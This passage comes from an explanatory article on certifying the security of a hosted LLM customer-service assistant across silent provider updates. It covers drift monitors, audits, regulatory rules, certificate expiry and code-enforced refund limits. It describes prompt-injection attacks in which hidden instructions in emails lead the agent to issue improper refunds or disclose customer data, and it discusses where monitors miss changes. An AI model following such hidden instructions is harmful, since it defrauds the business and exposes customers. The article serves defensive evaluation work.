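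*API-TAIL* missed substitutes that could be easier to attack than the advertised model. On long replies, its audit detected the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, at most 7% of the time. Endpoints with 4-bit weights passed on short replies. In 79% to 99% of tests, the audit also flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt, so a failed audit doesn't prove cheating.

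Both of these audits need a local copy of the model, which rules out GPT, Claude and Gemini. For closed models, the strongest option Cai and colleagues found is trusted hardware, a sealed part of the chip that can certify which software and weights produced a reply. It reduced throughput by less than 3% in their test with 64 simultaneous requests, but only the provider can install it.

### From an alarm to a security test

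Most of these monitors use harmless prompts, and none counts successful attacks, so they can show that the outputs or the backend changed, but not that security got worse. An update that made the shop's assistant much better at ignoring hidden instructions could set off the same alarm as one that made it worse.

Some alarms have nothing to do with security. In one of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, an older test flagged a hosted Mistral model every time because the host left out the space at the start of each reply. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. Parasail's hardware change might have altered the outcomes of a few borderline attacks, or none.

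Detecting no change is even less informative, because harmless probes are least likely to reach the layer with the largest well-supported effect on attacks. For example, sending the letter "x" is very unlikely to trigger the classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5. Suppose the shop's provider replaces a filter and 20 more of the 200 attacks succeed. The shop's score falls from 95 to 85, but the probabilities after "x" do not change. A perfectly stable endpoint can also be insecure, so Moonshot's clean record with Kimi K2 does not show how well the model resists attacks.

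An alarm is therefore a reason to rerun the attacks, with enough of them to detect a change of the size that matters. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests a simple way to organise the comparison. It records the type of outcome for each request, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. The drift between two versions is

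D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

where g₁ and g₂ are the outcomes that the two versions choose for request *x*. Suppose the shop reruns its 200 attacks along with 200 ordinary emails, and the outcome changes for 12 attacks and four ordinary emails. D is then 16/400, or 4%, and someone can read all 16 cases to see whether each change was for the better. Repeating those cases would show which of the changes were chance. The measure has a blind spot, because a reply that now includes another customer's address still counts as an answer. The team therefore has to judge the content of the replies as well.

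The shop also needs scheduled reruns, even when no alarm has sounded. Between reruns, it could use a few of its own attacks as daily probes, choosing ones that sometimes succeed because those respond most to small changes. If 20 such attacks each succeed half the time, chance alone would produce 16 or more successes on about 0.6% of days, or roughly twice a year. Unlike the letter "x", these probes would test the filters that matter, though a filter could still fail against attacks outside the 20.

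The provider's terms may limit how much of this testing a customer can do. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking outright or ban competitive uses in language broad enough to cover it. An outside firm that tests many providers and publishes the scores has more reason to check the contract first than a shop that tests its own assistant, since the shop isn't building a rival model.

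## What a certificate can claim about a system that changes

In March, the shop's testing team might issue a certificate that reads "Customer-service assistant, score 95, tested in March". An insurer who reads it in September wants to know about the assistant answering email then. Ristea and Mavroudis divide such a claim into two parts. The first is that the team attacked some system and it scored 95, and the second is that the assistant running now is the same system. Either part can be true when the other is false, and a bigger or better test in March strengthens the evidence only for the first.

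### An identifier that still leads to the system tested

An identifier is whatever people use to find the system again, such as "the shop's assistant, version 2.1, calling this model name". Resolution is the step from the identifier to an actual configuration, and it can fail, for example when a provider has retired a model and returns an error. An identifier has referential stability over a context if it always resolves to the same configuration within it. The context may be a period, a region, a group of users or a combination of these. A claim is bound if its identifier is stable over the whole context in which people will rely on the claim. An unbound claim may still be true of the system the team tested, but nobody can use the identifier to find that system and check.

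If every request on the afternoon of 3 March reached one configuration, the score of 95 holds for that afternoon. To extend the claim to September, the shop would need to know that the served configuration had stayed the same, which it doesn't know. Identifiers differ in how reliably they keep referring to the same thing. Git, a widely used program for tracking changes to code, computes a commit's identifier from its contents, so the identifier can't come to refer to something else. A branch name is supposed to move to newer commits as work continues, while a tag is supposed to stay put, though someone can move it. An alias for a hosted model is like a branch name. A dated snapshot is more like a tag, because it stays the same only if the provider keeps a promise not to change it.

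The definition doesn't settle how much a configuration can change before a name stops being stable. Ristea and Mavroudis require "the same configuration", but they also write that stability fails when a name leads to "materially different" ones. On the strict reading, none of the OpenAI names whose backend codes they collected was stable. On the looser reading, a new chip that rounds numbers slightly differently may not matter, but somebody has to decide which differences do. For the shop, a difference is material if it changes which attacks succeed, and the only direct way to find out is to run the attacks again. Proof that nothing has changed would therefore keep the March score valid without a new test, but proof of a change wouldn't show whether the score still holds.

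This uncertainty has already affected regulators. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which one xAI later deployed to fix the problem. A regulator who tested Grok afterwards could learn how it behaved that day, but couldn't compare it with the faulty version.

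An auditor who tests a model before its public release has a similar problem, because the released model may differ from the one tested. Without a stable identifier, the auditor has to either retest on a fixed schedule, even if nothing has changed, or treat every reply as possibly coming from an uncertified system. For regulatory decisions, Ristea and Mavroudis recommend trusted hardware of the kind Cai and colleagues tested, which would let the auditor see exactly when the configuration changed.

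### Certifying a process or a range

A certificate could cover a process instead of one exact configuration, such as "The shop runs its 200 attacks every month and switches off refunds if the score is below 90." An auditor can check this by inspecting the shop's records, and a provider's update can't make it false. This addresses the problem of identifiers well, but the certificate then guarantees less. If the provider weakens a filter the day after a monthly test, the shop can follow its process and still run a vulnerable assistant for a month. The insurer would also need the latest score and its date.

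A certificate could also state a range, such as "The assistant scores between 90 and 98." *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, by Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, proposes something similar. Because a model's outputs vary, the scheme lists the behaviours compatible with a property, such as robustness, instead of requiring one expected result. It awards the certificate if the application shows at least one complete set of these behaviours and its measurements meet the thresholds.

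Bena and colleagues tried the scheme on a tool that recommends which security checks to run on a cloud system. One test shuffled the list of available checks and measured how much the recommendations changed, from 0 for identical choices to 1 for completely different ones. The average was 0.52 with Google's Gemma 3 27B and 0.76 with DeepSeek-R1 70B. With a limit of 0.6, the tool would have passed with Gemma and failed with DeepSeek, although the rest of the application was the same. The researchers ran the models on their own server, so nobody could swap models without their knowledge. The shop has no such protection, and a range measured on one configuration doesn't automatically apply to the next.

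A score range that is meant to hold across updates predicts their effects, so the evidence for it has to come from updates too. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues generally that the unit of evidence has to match the claim, so twenty outputs from one build can't be counted as twenty systems. Running 2,000 attacks in March instead of 200 would measure the March configuration more precisely, but it would provide no evidence about the provider's next change.

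Suppose the shop has tested its assistant after 12 provider updates, and the score has stayed at 90 or above each time. Even if the updates were independent and all of the same kind, the share that would take the score below 90 could be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

at 95% confidence. To get that figure down to 5%, the shop would need 59 updates in a row without a failure, or almost five years of monthly changes. Updates also differ in kind, so a good record with new serving software is little reassurance about a retrained model. A range is therefore well supported for chance and for the small backend differences the team has measured, but poorly supported for new weights or filters.

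### How existing rules treat a change

Aviation has one of the strictest rules. DO-330 is a standard for qualifying the software tools that engineers use in certifying aircraft software. Relying on a guide to the standard, Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, distinguishes three situations. If the tool, its requirements, its records and its operating environment are all identical, the old qualification stands. If only the environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must analyse which parts of the earlier qualification remain valid and then requalify the tool.

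A change of any size matters if it affects the relationship between the tool's output and the certification objectives. The applicant must show that the qualification still holds, or it lapses. If the shop had to meet this standard, its certificate would be at risk even without an update, because the shop would have to show that the served configuration was the same or equivalent, and it can't see the configuration.

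Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a system classed as high-risk needs a new conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A refund assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk. For a system that does, even an unannounced update could qualify as a substantial modification, but someone has to notice the update before the system can be reassessed. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the Act assumes an audit remains informative until somebody declares a change, and that assumption fails for a hosted model.

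Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products such as smart cards and firewalls, attaches each certificate to a particular version. When the product changes, the developer analyses the effect. The certifying body can extend the certificate to the new version if the change is minor, but a major change requires a new evaluation. This works because the developer controls the versions, whereas the shop can't analyse the effect of a change it hasn't been told about.

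The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical AI plan for changes. According to Zietsman, the manufacturer defines in advance which kinds of change the algorithm may undergo and what level of performance would require a new submission. The shop could similarly write into its certificate that the assistant may move to a new model version if it first scores at least 90 on the same attacks. This would cover a planned switch between snapshots, but not a change to a filter, which takes effect before the shop can run any test.

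| Rule | What it approves | What calls for new evidence | Would a silent provider update count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-330 | A software tool in a stated environment | Any relevant change, unless the applicant shows equivalence | Yes, by default |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or purpose | Yes, if it affects compliance and someone notices |
| Common Criteria | One version of a product | A major change to the product | Yes, if it is major, but the scheme relies on the developer to report it |
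| FDA change plan | A medical product and its planned changes | A change outside the plan or a breach of its performance limits | Probably, if it changes the algorithm |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | A failure of that management | Not by itself |

A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 (the last row) has shown an auditor that it has a system for managing AI risks. The certificate isn't a security score, and it can remain valid while a particular assistant becomes much easier to attack.

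Banks have long had to carry out checks of this kind, but the requirement no longer clearly covers language models. The US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk required independent validation and continued monitoring, and Zietsman calls it the most mature framework in any sector. Srivastava (2026) notes in *R-BED* that regulators replaced it in April 2026, and that a footnote to the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

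### Certificates that lapse when something changes

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, at intervals, and carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would track the parts that change quickly.

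Brundage and colleagues propose that outsiders with access to confidential information audit the leading AI companies. This could help the shop more than anything it could do itself, since an auditor inside the provider could see a filter change directly. But the auditor might still have to rely on what the company chose to show. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two infeasible for now. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level.

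A certificate that lapses automatically also needs a threshold for which changes end it. OpenAI's backend codes differ between most pairs of requests, so a certificate that lapsed with every new code would expire almost as soon as testing ended. If only an announced change of model version ended the certificate, it would stay valid through the unannounced changes that cause score drift.

Srivastava tries to solve this by matching the response to the change. Every piece of evidence gets a record of the configuration that produced it, a review date, usually an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. The effect of a change depends on its size and on how heavily the evidence relies on the changed component:

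| Evidence relies on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Only slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

A claim whose evidence becomes invalid returns to "unresolved", which does not mean that it is false. For the shop, this is better than withdrawing every claim. A new model version would invalidate the results of the 200 attacks, but a test of the code that calculates refund amounts would stay valid because it doesn't depend on the model.

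An unannounced update is a problem here too, because the shop doesn't know which component changed or by how much. The cautious choice is to treat every confirmed alarm as a major change to the model. Small changes can also add up. If ten successive patches each let one more of the 200 attacks through, and the shop classed each patch as "no effect", the score would fall from 95 to 90 without a retest. Srivastava acknowledges that the method doesn't model this accumulation and suggests that organisations set their own limit. The method has no empirical validation yet, and the table contains illustrative defaults.

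Reynolds argues that an update reopens only the parts of an argument that it affects, so a retest doesn't have to start from nothing. The shop can't keep the 200 results, but it can keep its attack set and its rules for counting successes. It can also keep the evidence that its judge agrees with people, provided the new model's replies aren't so different that the judge starts to misread them. If the provider doesn't let the shop freeze a version and doesn't explain what has changed, Reynolds recommends a narrower or conditional approval. For example, the shop might let the assistant look up orders but require a person to issue refunds.

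Reusing evidence is riskier when it means combining old results with new ones because, in Reynolds's terms, two well-supported results don't necessarily form a well-supported chain. Suppose that in March, 20 of the 200 attacks got past the model and the shop's own filter stopped ten of those, giving the score of 95. The provider then releases a version that lets only ten attacks through. If the filter still stopped half, the score would rise to 97.5, but the filter's 50% success rate came from attacks that fooled the old model. If the ten attacks that fool the new one use wording the filter doesn't recognise, all ten succeed and the score is still 95. The shop therefore can't rely on the 97.5 figure without testing the whole assistant.

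### Lowering a score as it ages

Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes reducing a certified score continuously with time. The setting is an imagined economy in which AI agents may trade, sign contracts or manage budgets only up to a level that robustness tests have cleared. An agent's effective score is

R(t) = R₀ e^(−λt)

where R₀ is the score at certification, *t* is the time since then and λ sets the speed of decay. Baxi gives no value for λ and describes the decay as slow at first and then accelerating. An exponential does the opposite and loses the most points at the start.

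Suppose λ is 0.009 a month. The shop's score would fall from 95 to 90 in six months, to 85 after a year, and to 75 after a little over two years. F5 describes a much faster fall, from about 93 to the mid-70s in a couple of months. A λ high enough to match that fall would bring the score down to about 26 by the end of a year, even though the assistant might not have changed again.

No choice of λ can fix this, because provider changes can abruptly raise or lower scores. Evertz and colleagues measured a sharp fall in score from one GPT-3.5 snapshot to the next, while GPT-4's June 2023 version resisted the AIM jailbreak far better than the March version. A decaying score is too high just after an update that weakens the model, too low after one that strengthens it, and less and less accurate when nothing has changed.

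An exponential does fit the probability that the configuration is still the one tested. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of ν a year, the chance of none after *t* years is e^(−νt). Chauvin and colleagues' live monitor flagged 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has a 65% chance of no such change after six months and 42% after a year. These figures are only an illustration, because the rate varied greatly between providers and the monitor couldn't detect most changes to filters.

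If updates are as likely to help as to hurt, the best estimate of the score stays the same as the certificate ages but becomes less certain. A score of 95 from 200 independent attacks has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If each update typically moves the score by five points in either direction, the standard deviation grows to about 5 after one update and 10 after four. Large moves would mostly be falls, because a score of 95 can rise by at most five points. An ageing certificate should therefore keep its original score, show its date and give a wider range for the current score.

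The decay formula can still help set expiry dates. With a pass mark of 90 and λ at 0.009, a certificate would expire after about one month for a score of 91, six months for 95 and more than ten months for 99. Testing narrow passes sooner is reasonable, because a smaller change could make them fail. Baxi also proposes random spot checks, which become more likely the longer an agent has gone without one. An owner who doesn't know when the next test is can't make last-minute improvements to the assistant.

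Another of Baxi's rules cancels the certificate whenever a hash of the model's weights and architecture changes. A company that runs its own model could easily apply this rule, but the shop can't compute the hash because it has no access to the provider's weights. The hash also wouldn't change if the provider changed only a safety filter.

### What stays true after a model update

Some security claims don't depend on how the model behaves. If the shop's refund code rejects any payment above $50, it will block a $5,000 refund even if the model becomes easier to trick. The shop can verify this limit by reading the code and testing it at $49.99, $50 and $50.01, then certify the limit for as long as the code and the payment system stay the same.

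Srivastava works through an invented example, with made-up counts, of a refund agent that resembles the shop's assistant. Notes hidden in documents induce the agent to request an excessive refund in three of 20 trials, so the claim that such notes can't override refund policy is false. The designers then add a check on the server, outside the model. The agent still makes the bad requests, but none of 60 forced attempts ends in a payment. The example shows why a judge needs the record of tool calls, since the agent's final reply can look normal either way.

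With no successful attacks in 60 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 6%. That is a weak guarantee for a simple rule in code, and inspecting the code would give a stronger one. In the same example, a major model change invalidates the evidence for the server-side check, because the record lists the model as a critical dependency. This seems too cautious for a rule that compares a refund with a limit, but reasonable for the wider claim that money can't leave the shop improperly, because a new model might split one large refund into several small ones or find another tool that issues store credit.

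The shop's claims fall on both sides of this line:

| Claim about the assistant | What enforces it | After a provider update |
|---|---|---|
| No single refund above $50 | Code | Still holds |
| No more than $500 in refunds a day | Code | Still holds |
| Reads only the signed-in customer's orders | Code | Still holds |
| Refunds only customers who are entitled to one | Model | Needs a retest |
| Doesn't write anything the shop has forbidden | Model and filters | Needs a retest |
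| A person checks refunds above $30 | Code for the step, a person for the decision | The step holds, but its quality may change |

Code limits can't stop the misuse of an action they allow. The refund code can't distinguish a fraudulent request for $45 from a genuine one. If an attacker sends 50 emails a day, each asking for $45, and 5% succeed, the shop loses an average of about $113 a day. If an update raises the success rate to 25%, the average loss would be about $563 without a daily limit. With the limit, the shop loses at most $500 a day, whatever the model does. An insurer might find that figure more useful than the score, though it covers only money. No similar limit exists for an offensive reply that a customer posts online.

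Human approval is only partly durable as a safeguard, because code can guarantee that a refund waits for a person but not that the person reads the request carefully. Reynolds warns that reviewers may trust errors more when they are better written, so an update that changes only the model's style could make the check less effective. Srivastava would count human review as a safeguard only if the reviewer can block the action and the review has been tested with deliberate errors at a realistic workload.

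### Scores that nobody can check again

A certificate may need checking years later, for example in a dispute about a theft, when the model will probably no longer be available. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) analyses 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires technical documentation to be kept for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. Ku and Siddiqui point out that neither rule requires anyone to keep the model available, so the documentation can still exist more than eight years after the model is retired.

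Testing a replacement model doesn't reconstruct the old model's result. Groq, a company that hosts open models, recommended OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. On 50 test cases that each called for approval or refusal, the two models' usual decisions differed in 19, or 38%, and approvals fell from 23 to six with the replacement. Repeated runs of the same model rarely changed a decision, so chance variation was much smaller than this difference. The models had different reply length limits and reasoning settings, which may account for some of the gap. The test cases weren't attacks, but a difference this large is a good reason not to assume that a replacement will have the same security score.

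Both of those models have public weights, so someone could download the retired one and run it again, though not necessarily with the same serving software. Customers of closed models can't do that, but they may find the model on another platform for a while. Anthropic removed Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own service on 19 February 2026, but Google Cloud set a later shutdown date. Another platform may have different filters and software, so a result from there is only indirect evidence about the original endpoint.

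Good records preserve part of the test. If the shop stores every attack, reply, tool call and verdict, a later auditor can recount the successes and have a different judge score the same replies. The auditor can't find out from the records whether a slightly different email would have worked, or whether ten more runs would have given the same score. These tests can only be run while the model is still available, so a retirement notice is a good time to run any that might be needed in a future dispute.

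### A worked certificate entry

A useful certificate for the shop would look more like a laboratory record than a badge. All the details below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | Assistant 2.1, identified by the hash of its code, with a frozen copy of the order data |
| Model | Dated snapshot, called through the provider's own API from one account; metadata saved with every reply |
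| Settings | Reasoning effort set explicitly; order-lookup and refund tools switched on |
| Dates | 2 to 8 March 2026 |
| Attack set | Version 4: 200 emails with hidden instructions, five variants of each of 40 templates; ten templates kept secret |
| A success | Another customer's details disclosed, an unauthorised refund started or forbidden text written |
| Judge | Tool-call log for refunds; a self-hosted model for text, with 100 verdicts checked by a person |
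| Repetitions | Full set once a day for seven days |
| Result | 70 successes in 1,400 attempts, score 95.0; daily scores from 93.5 to 96.5 |
| Interval | 87 to 98 for new attacks of similar kinds |
| Ordinary requests | 196 of 200 handled correctly |
| Limits in code | $50 per refund and $500 a day, tested separately |
| Retest triggers | Any change to the shop's code, instructions or tools; an announced change to the model or filters; a confirmed monitoring alarm; a successful attack on the live assistant |
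| Expiry | 6 June 2026, or the model's retirement if that is earlier |

The interval is wide because, at a correlation of 0.5, 200 variants of 40 templates provide only about as much information as 67 independent attacks, and repeating them daily adds little more. Srivastava's rule is to set the tolerable failure rate before the test and accept a claim only if the whole interval lies within that limit. By that rule, the shop can report a score of 95, but it can't claim that the assistant would score at least 90 against similar attacks. With the same success rate, it would need about 84 templates to support that claim.

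Keeping ten templates secret guards against a misleading improvement in the score. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend splitting the prompts used to monitor a model into public and private groups, in case the provider adapts to those it knows, and the same precaution makes sense for attacks. If the score on the disclosed templates rises after an update while the score on the secret ones stays flat, the provider has probably trained against the known wording.

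When a trigger occurs, the entry's status should change from "current" to "awaiting retest". The March result is still a correct record of that test, and the limits in code still apply unless the shop has changed them. The team then reruns the attacks and issues a new dated entry, whether the score has risen or fallen.

The 90-day expiry is a judgement about cost and risk, not the result of a formula. It matters most when every trigger fails. Suppose the provider weakens a filter on 20 April without announcing it, and neither the monitoring nor a real attack reveals the change. The certificate then stays formally valid for another 47 days with a score that is too high, although the daily refund limit would still cap the shop's refund losses. A monthly expiry would shorten this period but triple the number of tests.
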